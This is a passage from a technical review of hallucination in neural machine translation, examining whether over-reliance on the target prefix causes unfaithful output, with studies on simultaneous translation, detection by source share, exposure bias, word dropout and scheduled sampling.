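Words with no counterpart in the source add to the overlap. "Er will gehen" means "He wants to go", where "to" follows from "wants" and matches no separate German word. Such a word can easily count as hallucinated and have a high TSSR even though it is correct. With the full source sentence available, the metric still flags 11.50 per cent of words for German and 19.43 per cent for Chinese, which gives a rough idea of how common this is. Some of the flagged words are real errors, but many are presumably harmless. Chinese has no articles, for example, so an English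 "the" often has nothing to align to.

Zhong and colleagues checked whether mistakes by the alignment tool had caused their result. People aligned 100 Chinese-English sentences from the wait-1 model by hand, and hallucinated words again clustered at high ratios. Judged against the human annotation, 95.0 per cent of the words the tool flagged were hallucinated, and it found 88.5 per cent of all hallucinated words. Tool error is therefore an unlikely explanation. Manual alignment does not remove the overlap, however, because a person who aligns "found" to "gefunden" will also see that the model had not read "gefunden".

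Two of Ma and colleagues' Chinese examples show the difference between reliance and faithfulness more clearly than the rates do. The first says that the US authorities are concerned about the case of a missing Saudi reporter. The second differs only in its last word, which changes "concerned" to "dissatisfied". A wait-3 model wrote "concerned" for both. When it chose that word, it had read the same eight source words and written the same five English words, so any measure of its reliance on the prefix would give the same result for both sentences. The translation was faithful to the first sentence but not the second because the sentences differed in a word the model had not yet read. A wait-5 model translated the second sentence correctly.

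Alignment can also miss serious errors. Ma and colleagues ran a model trained on full sentences under the wait-3 schedule, and for one Chinese sentence it produced "the us authorities have disappeared from saudi reporters". Every content word in this output corresponds to a Chinese word the model had read, so the hallucination rate would be close to zero.

### Training that forces a model to guess

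Some guesses cannot come from the prefix, because the model has not written anything yet. Deng and colleagues show a wait-3 model translating an English sentence about carbon dioxide from fossil fuels into Chinese. The model had read only "carbon dioxide released" when it began its translation with the Chinese for "NASA says", although the sentence mentions neither NASA nor anyone speaking. It presumably took the phrase from patterns in its news training data.

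Chen and colleagues trace a similar error to how wait-k models learn. The Chinese source said that an operation was a complete success after 295 minutes, and the model wrote "the two countries had a complete success in the operation after 295 minutes". Chinese puts the time phrase first, while English references often begin with the subject. One training pair starts with "after China's entry into the WTO" in Chinese and with "the two countries" in English. When trained on that pair, a wait-k model has to predict "the two countries" after reading only about the entry. It may then learn to produce "the two countries" after other time phrases.

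A differently worded reference can remove the need to guess. Under wait-2, a model learning to produce "We found him" must supply the verb after reading three German words, but for "We have found him" it supplies "found" after four, when it has read "gefunden". Chen and colleagues generated such references automatically by running a full-sentence model, which isn't trained to guess, under the wait-k schedule. This method also produces nonsense such as the vanishing authorities, so they kept only the 40 per cent of translations closest to the human ones. Adding these to the original training data reduced the average hallucination rate for Chinese to English by 1.4 points, or about a fifth, and raised BLEU by 2.2.

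Without filtering, such references can differ greatly from human translations. Guo and colleagues' references had a BLEU score of only 21.87 against the human versions at $k = 1$. As a compromise, they trained a small additional network to rewrite the human translation, using reinforcement learning to reward it both for resembling the version that needs no guessing and for staying close to the human translation. These *tailored references* scored 79.67 against the human translation at $k = 1$ and cut the share of words the model had to guess in training from 28.17 to 19.84 per cent. At $k = 3$ the cut was much smaller, from 8.68 to 8.29 per cent. Models trained on tailored references hallucinated less by Chen and colleagues' measure, which does not penalise correct guesses.

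Another approach is to select training sentences rather than rewrite them. Deng and colleagues had a full-sentence model translate millions of English sentences, then selected those that divided into short chunks and kept a similar word order in translation. For English to Chinese, the share of training words that required a guess fell from 23.92 per cent with random selection to 13.86 per cent, and the hallucination rate fell from 10.69 to 8.16 per cent. Their metric counts correct guesses as hallucinations, so part of this drop may only mean the model guessed less often. But BLEU rose by 0.84 points, which would be unlikely if the model had mainly given up good guesses.

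Guo, Zhang and Feng (2023), in *Glancing Future for Simultaneous Machine Translation*, leave the references alone and temporarily give the model more of the source. If a sentence has $J$ words and the schedule allows $g$ of them, the model sees

$$g + \alpha (J - g)$$

words during training. The fraction $\alpha$ starts at 1, which reveals the whole sentence, and shrinks to 0.05. With a 24-word source of which the schedule allows four words, the model sees all 24 at first, 14 when $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, and five at the end. This also lowered the hallucination rate.

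Most of the gain in quality came from always showing the model a small part of the remaining source, rather than from gradually reducing how much it saw. On German to English with the shortest delay, BLEU was 22.30 with the full method, 21.74 when the model saw 5 per cent of the remaining source throughout training, and 19.71 when $\alpha$ shrank all the way to zero. The extra source perhaps helps because the model has to guess less when its output depends on a word slightly ahead.

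All of these methods reduced hallucination, although none targets the model's use of its prefix. At least some of the unfaithful output in simultaneous translation therefore seems to come from training models to predict words before they have seen enough of the source. The prefix may still influence what the model guesses, as when "the two" makes "countries" more likely.

### Simultaneous translation with large language models

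Recent systems built on large language models tend to wait before committing to a translation. Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026), in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, describe a contest entry in which one model transcribes speech and another, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, translates the transcript. Qwen translates again each time new audio arrives, and the system commits only the opening words on which consecutive attempts agree. If Qwen proposed "We have seen him" and then "We have found him", the system would commit only "We have". On English to German, the entry scored 5.82 points higher than the team's 2025 system on XCOMET-XL, a metric related to COMET.

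Committed words still become the prefix, and in rare cases they stopped the translation. The model would predict a full stop too early and with too much confidence, and the end-of-output marker then remained the most likely next token even as more source text came in. Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues fixed this by allowing the system to rewrite its last two tokens when it detected the problem, and they have not seen the failure since. Adding source text had no effect until the prefix changed too, which is much more direct evidence of over-reliance than a high TSSR. However, this evidence concerns one kind of token, and they do not report the number of cases.

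Other work adapts the model or the task to incomplete input. *Direct Simultaneous Translation Activation for Large Audio-Language Models* (2025) describes training on speech recordings cut off partway, so that the model learns what to do when a word it needs has not yet arrived. *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (2026) describes experiments where GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B could imitate human interpreters by reading on while a phrase was incomplete, dropping filler words or condensing repetition. The hallucination rate is a poor measure of such a system because it is based only on the words in the output and does not count important content that the model leaves out.

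The very short delays that produce the highest hallucination rates are also unpopular with users. Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues recall that their 2025 system was much faster than the contest winner but translated less well, and that human judges clearly preferred the slower system.

### Long outputs and small training sets

Under wait-k, the source and the prefix grow together, whereas in ordinary translation the source is complete from the start and only the prefix grows. Voita and colleagues found that source share declined over the course of a translation at every sentence length they tested.

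Zhang and colleagues report a similar decline in Llama-2-7B-chat as it translated from Chinese to English. The drop was steep with a simple prompt and no further training. The test probably exaggerates it, because the sentences came from the set the team had selected for low source contribution and the outputs differed in length, with some running past 150 tokens. The averages for late positions therefore include only the longest outputs. Few single sentences need so many tokens, so many of these outputs are likely to be failures. Voita and colleagues avoid this distortion by using equal-length test sets.

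Some decline is normal. To show that models rely too much on the prefix in long outputs, researchers would have to find that the share falls further in unfaithful translations than in faithful ones of the same length.

A model can also have the whole source but too little training in using it. Voita and colleagues found that models trained on more data had a higher source share, concentrated on fewer source tokens, as if the models had become more certain which words mattered. Both results held whether the models processed human translations or their own. This fits the idea that models learn to use the prefix more easily and need more examples to use the source well.

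More data did not have the same benefit when part of the source was missing. Deng and colleagues increased their randomly selected English sentences from seven million to 70 million, but the hallucination rate for English to Chinese fell only from 10.69 to 10.52 per cent. They kept the number of training steps constant, so each sentence in the larger set was repeated fewer times. When they made the same increase with sentences chosen to require less guessing, the rate fell from 8.16 to 7.26 per cent.

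## Does leaning on the prefix cause unfaithful output, or only accompany it?

Heavy reliance on the prefix may be only a symptom of a model's failure to interpret the source. To test whether it also causes errors, researchers have made models continue from unsuitable prefixes, weakened the signal from the source, and compared real hallucinations with sound translations.

### Forcing an unrelated prefix

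Voita and colleagues gave an English-French model a source sentence and, as a prefix, the opening of a translation of an unrelated sentence, in good French. The source share was far lower at every position than with the reference translation as prefix, and one unrelated token was enough to lower it. The source's remaining contribution was spread thinly over many words, as if the model had not identified the relevant ones.

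Here the researchers changed only the prefix, so the prefix must have caused the drop in source share. But they measured only reliance and did not test faithfulness by checking whether the model's next word was wrong. A low source share can be reasonable in this situation, as it is for "much" after "Thank you very".

The researchers also supplied the unrelated prefix. The source share was higher when the prefix was the model's own translation than when it was a human reference. Voita and colleagues suggest that model-written text is easier to continue because it has fewer rare words, simpler syntax and a word order closer to the source's. The random-prefix test therefore shows how a model may behave after its output has gone badly wrong, but not how it first goes wrong.

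### Why a bad opening can survive

Wang and Sennrich examined how strongly a model favours the right translation over an unrelated one. They fed sentences from other fields to their medical German-English model. For each sentence, they recorded the probability of every token in the reference translation and in a *distractor*, a random English sentence of the same length from the medical test set. The model gave the reference's tokens clearly higher probability only in the first few steps. After that, the two had about the same probability.

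Suppose a model gives the first two tokens of a reference a probability of 0.2 each, the first two of a distractor 0.05 each, and all later tokens in both 0.5. After two tokens, the reference is 16 times as probable as the distractor. The ratio is the same after twenty tokens, because the model penalizes the distractor only for its wrong opening and not for continuing in the same vein.

This matters for beam search, the usual search procedure, which keeps several partial translations and drops the least probable at each step. Keeping more partial translations gives an unlikely opening a better chance of being kept in the early steps, and later steps do little to remove it. On unfamiliar kinds of text, one of Wang and Sennrich's models hallucinated in 27 per cent of cases when it kept one partial translation, 33 per cent when it kept four and 39 per cent when it kept fifty.

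The comparison with distractors is not quite fair, because the distractors were medical English, which was familiar to the model, and the references were not. Unfamiliar wording would make a reference less probable even for a model that used the source properly. But Wang and Sennrich found a similar pattern on medical sources, where the reference and distractor are both medical. The main difference was that the first few tokens of the reference were much more probable than those of the distractor. Hallucination rates were 1 to 2 per cent on medical text and 33 to 35 per cent elsewhere. The model seems poor at rejecting a wrong continuation in both settings, but it rarely starts wrongly on familiar text. Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias is "partially to blame" for hallucinations, which seems about right.

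### Source share as a warning sign

If low reliance on the source produces hallucinations, it should also appear in hallucinations that nobody provoked, which are rare. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, collected 3,415 German-English translations of ordinary in-domain text, of which annotators judged 323 to be hallucinations. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used this set to test whether source share could detect hallucinations. They computed each token's source share with ALTI+, averaged it over the translation, and treated a low average as suspicious. For comparison, they used the average log-probability of the translation's tokens, a simple measure of the model's confidence.

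| | Source share | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached hallucinations: AUC | 98.7 | 93.5 |
| Fully detached hallucinations: precision at 90% recall | 67.4 | 31.0 |
| All hallucinations: AUC | 84.9 | 83.0 |
| All hallucinations: precision at 90% recall | 12.5 | 13.9 |

AUC is the percentage of cases in which the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random hallucination than to a random translation that is not a hallucination, so guessing gives 50. Precision at 90 per cent recall is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector is set to catch 90 per cent of all hallucinations.

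Source share is an excellent sign of fully detached translations, in which nothing has any basis in the source, but a much weaker sign of hallucinations in general. Its precision for those is 12.5 per cent, a small gain over the 9.5 per cent that flagging every translation would give. Some partly detached hallucinations had source shares like those of fully detached output, while others had source shares like those of ordinary errors. Averaging probably explains some of this, since an invented phrase has little effect on the average source share of a long, otherwise sound sentence.

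Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, repeated the test on one multilingual model's translations in 18 directions, including some with little training data, such as English to Yoruba. The score was the proportion of cases in which a detector correctly ranked two translations by severity. Source share scored 0.74 and log-probability 0.79, so source share's advantage in German to English did not hold generally for whole sentences. Source share was better than log-probability at picking out individual hallucinated words.

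The same team also multiplied the output of every cross-attention layer by 0.3, which weakens the signal the decoder receives from the source but not the one it receives from the prefix. The translations then contained more hallucinations and omissions. This is the best evidence of causation in any of these studies, because it shows that a weak source signal is enough to make a model unfaithful.

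Natural hallucinations need not arise in this way, and the detection scores suggest that many do not. Source share scored higher than log-probability on the induced errors (0.83 against 0.72), but lower on natural hallucinations. When Dale and colleagues matched the two sets for the number of errors of each type, source share still did better on induced errors (0.83) than on natural ones (0.77). If a weak source signal lay behind most natural hallucinations, source share, which measures that signal, should detect them about as well as it detects induced errors.

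### Hallucinations with a high source share

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) report a result that contradicts the simple causal account. They took 50,000 sentence pairs from the training data of an English-Chinese model and altered the English slightly by deleting letters, capitalising words or adding a token at the beginning. They counted a hallucination when the model had translated the original sentence reasonably well but its translation of the altered sentence shared almost nothing with the first translation. In one case, the English said that the group Republicans Abroad was not running a similar election. With a few letters deleted, the model produced a Chinese notice about administrators' right to delete comments.

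This gave 623 pairs of sound and hallucinated translations from misspellings, 270 from capital letters and 1,307 from added tokens. The model generated these hallucinations entirely by itself, unlike the continuations of forced prefixes. Their source share was slightly higher than that of the sound translations, by about 0.1.

The hallucinations differed more clearly in how contributions were distributed within the source. A few source tokens, mostly near the beginning of the sentence, contributed disproportionately. The distribution also stayed nearly the same from step to step, whereas in a sound translation it moves through the source as the model writes. Xu and colleagues measured this by treating the source contributions at each step as a vector and comparing neighbouring stretches of output by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. Similarity was 2.16 standard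 deviations higher in hallucinations without repetitive loops, and 3.16 higher in repetitive ones. The end-of-sentence marker, which earlier researchers had suspected, contributed about as much in hallucinations (10.8 per cent) as in sound translations (11.2 per cent).

Xu and colleagues then trained a tiny classifier on about 1,000 of these provoked examples and tested it on natural hallucinations in kinds of text absent from the translation models' training data. Its AUC was 91.4 for German to English and 96.5 for English to Chinese. Without the measure of step-to-step similarity, the figures fell to 76.6 and 80.0. The classifier did not use the total source share, so a detector can work without that measure, though it may still be useful.

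These patterns do not rule out the prefix as a cause either. If a model takes the same information from the source at every step, the source cannot explain why it writes "administrators" at one step and "comments" at another. Most of the difference must come from the prefix, which does change. A source share of 0.6 that is always spread over the same tokens may therefore guide a translation less than a share of 0.5 that shifts to the right word each time. However, the encoder mixes information between tokens, so the decoder may get different information from a token even when that token's credit stays steady. Xu and colleagues have refuted the claim that hallucinations always come with a low source share, but the prefix could still be determining words that the source should determine.

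### Why the studies disagree

The attribution method cannot explain the conflict between Voita and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, because both used relevance propagation with the same settings. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the prefixes instead. A model can continue its own hallucination more easily than a random sentence forced on it, and Voita and colleagues had already seen higher source shares with text that is easy for the model to continue.

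Xu and colleagues did use a different method from the detection studies. ALTI+ and relevance propagation both show the source share falling when prefixes are forced, but none of these studies applied both methods to the same natural hallucinations. The two methods also treat uninformative source tokens differently. ALTI+ gave the end-of-sentence marker almost no credit in Ferrando and colleagues' tests, while the marker got about a tenth of the source's credit in Xu and colleagues' tests. A model fixated on a few uninformative tokens could therefore get a low source share from one method and a high one from the other.

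Another difference is that the detection studies averaged over whole translations, while Xu and colleagues used 30-token sources and cut the translations off after 15 tokens, so their averages leave out the later steps, where the prefix is long and its share normally larger. The trigger may also matter, since a misspelled or added token can receive credit simply because it is odd. Severity is a less likely explanation, because Xu and colleagues studied severe hallucinations, the type that low source share detected best in the German-English data.

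### Mismatched and memorised training pairs

Some hallucinations may come from the training data. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to 160,000 genuine German-English ones. They varied how often the mismatched sentences recurred, then inspected the trained models' translations of 21 test sentences by hand.

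| Mismatched pairs added | Typical failure | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Varied sources, varied translations | Unrelated text | 7 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| Varied sources, 21 repeated translations | Unrelated text, often copied from training | 9 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| 21 repeated sources, varied translations | Repetitive loops | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 |

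In the last row, unlike the two above it, the test sentences were the repeated sources themselves, which had appeared in training with wrong translations. One model trained with repeated translations turned a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation into "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." The altered models' BLEU scores on the normal test set stayed within about 0.4 points of the original's, so a developer watching only BLEU would have missed the problem. Raunak and colleagues also found that two common ways of producing training data with translation models can amplify such patterns.

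The test used only twenty-one sentences, but it was a proper experiment, in which only the training data changed and hallucinations followed. In a mismatched pair, the prefix helps predict the translation but the source does not, so training on such pairs rewards a model for ignoring the source. Mismatched data may therefore be one of the things that teach a model to over-rely on its prefix, and the experiment does not establish it as an alternative explanation. Raunak and colleagues did not measure source share, which would have helped to decide between the two.

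Hallucinations linked to memorisation are harder to explain by reliance on the prefix. Raunak and colleagues trained many models on random subsets of the data and scored each sentence pair by how much better the models translated it when it had been in their training set. They then inserted a common word at the beginning of the source sentence in the 100 highest-scoring pairs and in 100 random others. Of the memorised sentences, 51 produced a hallucination, compared with one of the random ones. The gap depends on the measure of memorisation, and was only 8 to 4 when translations had to match the reference exactly to count.

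A model that has memorised a pair may recognise the source from a few tokens and reproduce the rest from memory, so damaging those tokens would disrupt this. Consistent with this, the models' attention was more concentrated for memorised sources than for random ones. Xu and colleagues found similarly concentrated contributions, and they too had altered sentences from the training data, some of which their model may have memorised. This would explain how a translation can be unfaithful while its source share stays high, because the model would be responding to too little of the source.

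### Do errors build up?

The case that the prefix causes unfaithful output also depends on whether one error leads to others. Translations are often less accurate in their second half, which many researchers had blamed on accumulating errors. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by training models to write each sentence backwards. If accumulation were the main cause, these models should do worst at the beginning of the sentence, which they write last.

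In German, English and Chinese output, the left half of the sentence was more accurate whether the model wrote from left to right or from right to left. In Japanese output, the right half was more accurate in both directions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to grammar. English tends to put the main subject first and add modifiers after it, whereas Japanese puts the modifiers first, and the modifiers are harder to predict.

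They then supplied the correct preceding words at every step. For English to Chinese, this raised the BLEU score of the left half by 1.70 and of the right half by 2.64. For the backward model, the left half gained 2.82 and the right half 1.77. In both directions, earlier mistakes had done more harm to the half written later. Correct prefixes did not remove the difference in accuracy between the halves, so accumulated mistakes explain only part of it.

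He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found an even smaller effect in language models that continue Wikipedia articles. They compared how the models continued genuine passages and their own text. Genuine passages improved the scores by only about 1 per cent, and the gap did not widen as the passage grew from 20 to 60 words. At the longest length, human raters gave the continuations 3.61 and 3.59 out of 5 for quality. Shuffling the words of a genuine passage lowered the scores by more, 6 to 10 per cent, but this effect faded as the model wrote on, which they call *self-recovery*.

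Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They measured error as the difference between the model's probabilities and those of a second version with extra training on the test material. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error per token on correct prefixes. Over $T$ tokens of the model's own text, the total error $E$ should lie between two limits:

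$$T\epsilon \le E \le T^2\epsilon$$

The lower limit applies if errors do not accumulate, and the upper limit if they accumulate as badly as possible. The excess error is the percentage by which $E$ exceeds $T\epsilon$. It grew steadily with length. In texts of up to 512 tokens, it was 61 per cent when the model always took the most probable token and 39 per cent when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. Arora and colleagues point out that perplexity, the standard score for language models, does not capture this error accumulation because it is computed on correct prefixes.

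He and colleagues found little accumulation in short passages, while Arora and colleagues found more in long ones. These results are closer than they look. An excess of 61 per cent makes the total 1.6 times the lower limit, while the upper limit for 500 tokens is 500 times the lower one. If the excess grows evenly with length, it is about 4 per cent after 30 tokens, the length of a longish sentence.

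Neither experiment settles the question for translation, because neither model had a source to be faithful to. A language model has recovered once its text reads well again. By that standard, "Do not drive or use machines" is a full recovery from the opening "Do not", even though the source was about people who deny the truth. Voita and colleagues did not test recovery either, because they supplied an unrelated prefix at every position, so the model never had the chance to return to the source in its own continuation.

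### Starting an error and continuing it

When a translation is wrong from its first word, as with the football player, reliance on the prefix cannot have started the error, because the prefix was still empty. It may still have kept the error going. Errors that begin later in a sentence could have started from reliance on the prefix or from something else.

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) shows that the start of an unsupported passage is easier to detect from a model's token probabilities than the rest of it. The study used answers, summaries and descriptions that three Llama 2 models and a Mistral model had written from supplied material, in which annotators had marked every unsupported passage. For each token, it computed the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is high when the model is undecided among many tokens. Entropy separated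 the first token of an unsupported passage from supported text with an AUC of nearly 80. For later tokens in the passage, the AUC was only slightly above 50, which is little better than guessing. The typical passage was six to eight tokens long, so entropy barely distinguished most of its tokens from supported text.

A natural reading is that the model is uncertain, picks something the input doesn't support, and then continues fluently from its own choice. This fits Wang and Sennrich's finding that a translation model gives a wrong translation low probability only at the start. The word-level examples in HalOmi also fit this reading, since low log-probability tended to flag the beginnings of words and sentences, while low source share tended to flag the endings.

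But correct phrases behave much the same way. Once a model has written "Saudi", "Arabia" is easy to predict, whether or not the source mentions the country. Low entropy doesn't show whether the confidence came from the prefix, the source or something the model memorised. The signal at the first token also varied widely between responses. Snel and Oh's result justifies treating the start and the continuation of an error separately, but it does not prove that the prefix causes the continuation.

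On current evidence, reliance on the prefix looks more like a cause of long errors than of errors in general. A misspelling, an unfamiliar subject or a badly learned training pair can start an error, and the model's tendency to continue what it has already written then extends the error from a word to a whole sentence. This explanation fits both the distractor probabilities and the strong link between low source share and fully detached output, but no experiment has tested it directly.

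### What an experiment would have to change

A direct test would keep the model and the source fixed, change only the prefix or the model's use of it, and have people judge whether the output is faithful. One could take natural hallucinations, replace the first wrong token with a correct one, and let the model continue. If the rest became faithful, the wrong prefix had been sustaining the error. If the output became unfaithful again, the model probably could not interpret the source. The replacement token would have to be chosen carefully, because a content word such as "found" also gives the model part of the answer, while "The" gives it very little. The reverse test would insert one wrong token into a faithful translation and record how often the model's continuation became faithful again.

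In the cross-attention experiment, weakening the source signal caused unfaithful output, but a remedy would have to do the reverse and remove unfaithful output by restoring the balance. To test whether this works, researchers would have to gradually weaken the signal from the prefix in sentences on which the model normally hallucinates. If reliance on the prefix is a cause, hallucinations should become rarer as the signal weakens, at least until the grammar breaks down.

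Changing how a model is trained is a less precise intervention. Minimum risk training reduced hallucinations in Wang and Sennrich's experiments and raised the source share in Voita and colleagues', but it scores whole translations instead of single tokens, so it changes much more than the use of the prefix. Disturbing the prefix during training makes the task harder in general, which can improve a model for reasons unrelated to its reliance on the prefix. A fair comparison would include a second model trained with its *source* disturbed to the same degree.

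## Does training on a disturbed prefix reduce unfaithful output?

Under teacher forcing, every prefix a model sees in training is correct, so the model never learns to rely on it less. Several training methods deliberately corrupt the prefix by blanking out words, replacing them with wrong ones or changing their order, while still training the model to predict the correct next word.

The case for training on a disturbed prefix follows from the training penalty, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. After "Thank you very", a model that can already guess "much" reduces its penalty by only about 0.05 by using the source. If training blanks out "you" and "very", the same model might give "much" a probability of 0.10. The penalty is then 2.3, and using the source would remove most of it.

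### Word dropout

The method began as a fix for a similar problem outside translation. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built one network that turns a sentence into a single vector, which plays the role of the source, and another that reconstructs the sentence from it. The second network almost always learned to ignore the vector, because predicting each word from the words before it was easier. The first network then received almost no training signal for improving the vector, so further training did not fix the problem.

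One of Bowman and colleagues' remedies, *word dropout*, replaces a random share of the words in the prefix with a marker for an unknown word. To check whether the vector now carried information, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the vector does not depend on the sentence. Their model's KL divergence was 2 with an ordinary prefix and 15 when every word of the prefix was replaced.

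Disturbing more of the prefix, however, made the output less fluent. When training kept three quarters of the prefix, the model still wrote good sentences. When it kept half, the model wrote that someone "laughed again, once again, once again", and when it kept nothing, one sample began "i i hear some of of of".

Word dropout can also improve a model for a reason unrelated to the source. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) cites a 2017 explanation that blanking out words acts as smoothing. The model has to predict the same word from many partial versions of its context, which stops it from depending on one exact sequence it may have seen only once. A language model with no source benefits from this too, so a better score after word dropout does not show that a translation model uses its source more.

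Bowman and colleagues dropped each word with the same probability. The later *Learning to Drop Out* (2022) instead selects words adversarially, to make prediction harder.

### The same sentence under each method

The table applies the main methods to "Wir haben ihn gefunden" and its translation "We found him". The wrong words are invented.

| Method | Prefix the model sees | Word it must predict |
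|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | We found | him |
| Word dropout, blanks | We (blank) | him |
| Word dropout, random words | We lamp | him |
| Scheduled sampling | We saw | him |
| Target-constrained tuning | "We found", then "We (blank)" | him, both times |
| Reversed target | him | found |
| Target in source order | We | him |
| Replaced words, with "Schach" for "ihn" in the source | We found | chess |

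In scheduled sampling, "saw" is the model's own prediction, so the disturbed prefix resembles one from real use, where a model is far more likely to have written "We saw" than "We lamp". The last three methods change both the prefix and the words to be predicted, and are designed to produce bad English or nonsense.

### What word dropout does to the source share

Voita and colleagues trained two English-French models to compare noise in the prefix with noise in the source. They replaced 10 per cent of the target words with random ones for one model, and 10 per cent of the source words for the other.

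When the models had to continue unrelated French sentences, target-side dropout raised the source share and source-side dropout lowered it. When they continued their own translations, target-side dropout raised the share again, and source-side dropout hardly changed it. If noise in general caused the increase, both kinds of dropout should have raised the share. Disturbing the prefix therefore makes the models rely more on the source.

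Although the source contributed more, its contribution was not better targeted. With the models' own translations as prefixes, both kinds of dropout spread the contributions over more source words, whereas training on more data concentrates them on fewer. A model trained with dropout may have learned that its prefix is unreliable without learning which source words matter. Voita and colleagues did not count hallucinations in this test or their others.

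### Scheduled sampling when the source is incomplete

Zhong and colleagues did count hallucinations. They trained their German-English wait-k models with scheduled sampling, the method of Bengio and colleagues, which works through each training sentence as follows:

1. The model predicts the next token, and training penalises it by $-\log p$ for the reference token, as usual.
2. With probability $\epsilon$, training adds the reference token to the prefix. Otherwise it adds a token that the model itself predicts.
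3. The model moves to the next position with whatever prefix has resulted.

Training starts with $\epsilon = 1$, which is teacher forcing, and gradually lowers $\epsilon$. The hallucination rate below is the percentage of output words that don't align with any source word read so far.

| | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=7$ | $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ordinary training | 19.69 | 26.76 | 29.61 | 31.10 | 32.03 |
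| BLEU, scheduled sampling | 20.53 | 27.32 | 30.23 | 31.73 | 32.34 |
| Gain in BLEU | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Hallucination rate, ordinary training | 31.28 | 22.57 | 18.58 | 16.41 | 15.21 |
| Hallucination rate, scheduled sampling | 30.85 | 21.62 | 17.84 | 15.16 | 13.84 |
| Fall in hallucination rate | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 1.25 | 1.37 |

All ten changes are improvements, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But they are small, and Zhong and colleagues call them modest. In relative terms, hallucinations fell by about 1 per cent at $k = 1$ and 9 per cent at $k = 9$. Scheduled sampling therefore helped least where the source was scarcest, although those models seemed to need it most.

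The hallucination rate fell least at $k = 1$, which makes sense if most hallucinations there are words that the model has to produce before reading the source words they translate. Relying less on "We" does not help a model find the verb if it has not yet read "gefunden". But BLEU rose most at $k = 1$, so much of that gain must have come from something other than fewer hallucinated words.

The TSSR, the ratio of the prefix's largest effect to the source's, also fell. Scheduled sampling does not show the model erased words, so the ratio did not fall merely because the model had trained on the erasures used to measure it. Hallucinated words became rarer at high ratios but more common at low ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the method removes hallucinations that depend on the prefix and indirectly adds others that depend on the source. A simpler reading is that many of them are the same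 hallucinations. A word whose ratio drops from 3 to 1 can move from the first group to the second and still be wrong. On that reading, training made the model rely less on its prefix for many words without making those words any more faithful.

Zhong and colleagues did not examine detached hallucinations, because they knew of no reliable automatic way to detect them. These errors are the most closely linked to a low source share in ordinary translation, so the test left out the cases where relying less on the prefix might help most.

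### The objection to scheduled sampling

When scheduled sampling changes a word in the prefix, it leaves the rest of the reference unchanged, so the rest may no longer fit the prefix. Suppose the reference is "We have found him", but after "We" the model predicts "found". Scheduled sampling adds "found" to the prefix, but the next target word is still the third word of the reference, which is also "found", so the model is trained to write "We found found".

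Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this is a flaw in the objective itself. Huszár's proof uses sequences of two symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with $P$ for their true distribution and $Q$ for the model's. When training keeps the real $x_1$, the best prediction for the second symbol is $P(x_2 \mid x_1)$. When it substitutes the model's own symbol, the model never sees the real one, so the best it can do is $P(x_2)$, the overall frequency of each second symbol. If the model already predicts the first symbol correctly, the optimum is a mixture of the two:

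$$Q(x_2 \mid x_1) = \epsilon\, P(x_2 \mid x_1) + (1-\epsilon)\, P(x_2)$$

This equals the true distribution for every $P$ only when $\epsilon = 1$, which is teacher forcing. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the ideal model's predictions stop depending on the prefix and reflect only how common each symbol is at each position. Statisticians call such a method *inconsistent* because it would not recover the true distribution even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

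Suppose "We found him" and "We have found him" are equally common translations. After "We found", the next word should always be "him". With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the optimum gives "him" a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and gives the remaining 0.25 to a second "found".

Huszár's sequences have no source. If a source $x$ is added, every probability in the formula also depends on $x$, so as $\epsilon$ approaches zero the model ignores its prefix but not its source. This would ruin a language model, but a translation model that relies too much on its prefix does need to rely on it less. Ignoring the prefix entirely goes too far, because neighbouring words may then stop fitting together when a sentence has several good translations, as most do.

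To explain how scheduled sampling had helped to win an image captioning contest in 2015, Huszár suggested that training had stopped before it reached the flawed optimum and that the improvement was partly luck. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts that the method is inconsistent and proposes using a second network, a classifier, to guide training instead. It also notes that scheduled sampling has the practical advantage of not needing a second network. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) recounts another criticism, made in 2017, that the training signal does not distinguish an isolated mistake from one that leads to others.

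Researchers have kept trying to fix scheduled sampling for translation. *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) combines it with a technique that discourages a network from overwriting what it learned earlier.

### Plausible and random mistakes

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, tested whether the kind of error in the prefix matters. They trained language models on text in which about 10 per cent of the context tokens were wrong but every token to be predicted was correct. The wrong tokens were either random or plausible ones chosen by a small language model. Training with plausible errors hurt performance on clean text more, raising the average penalty per token by 0.04 to 0.07 more than training with random errors did in SmolLM2 and Qwen3 models.

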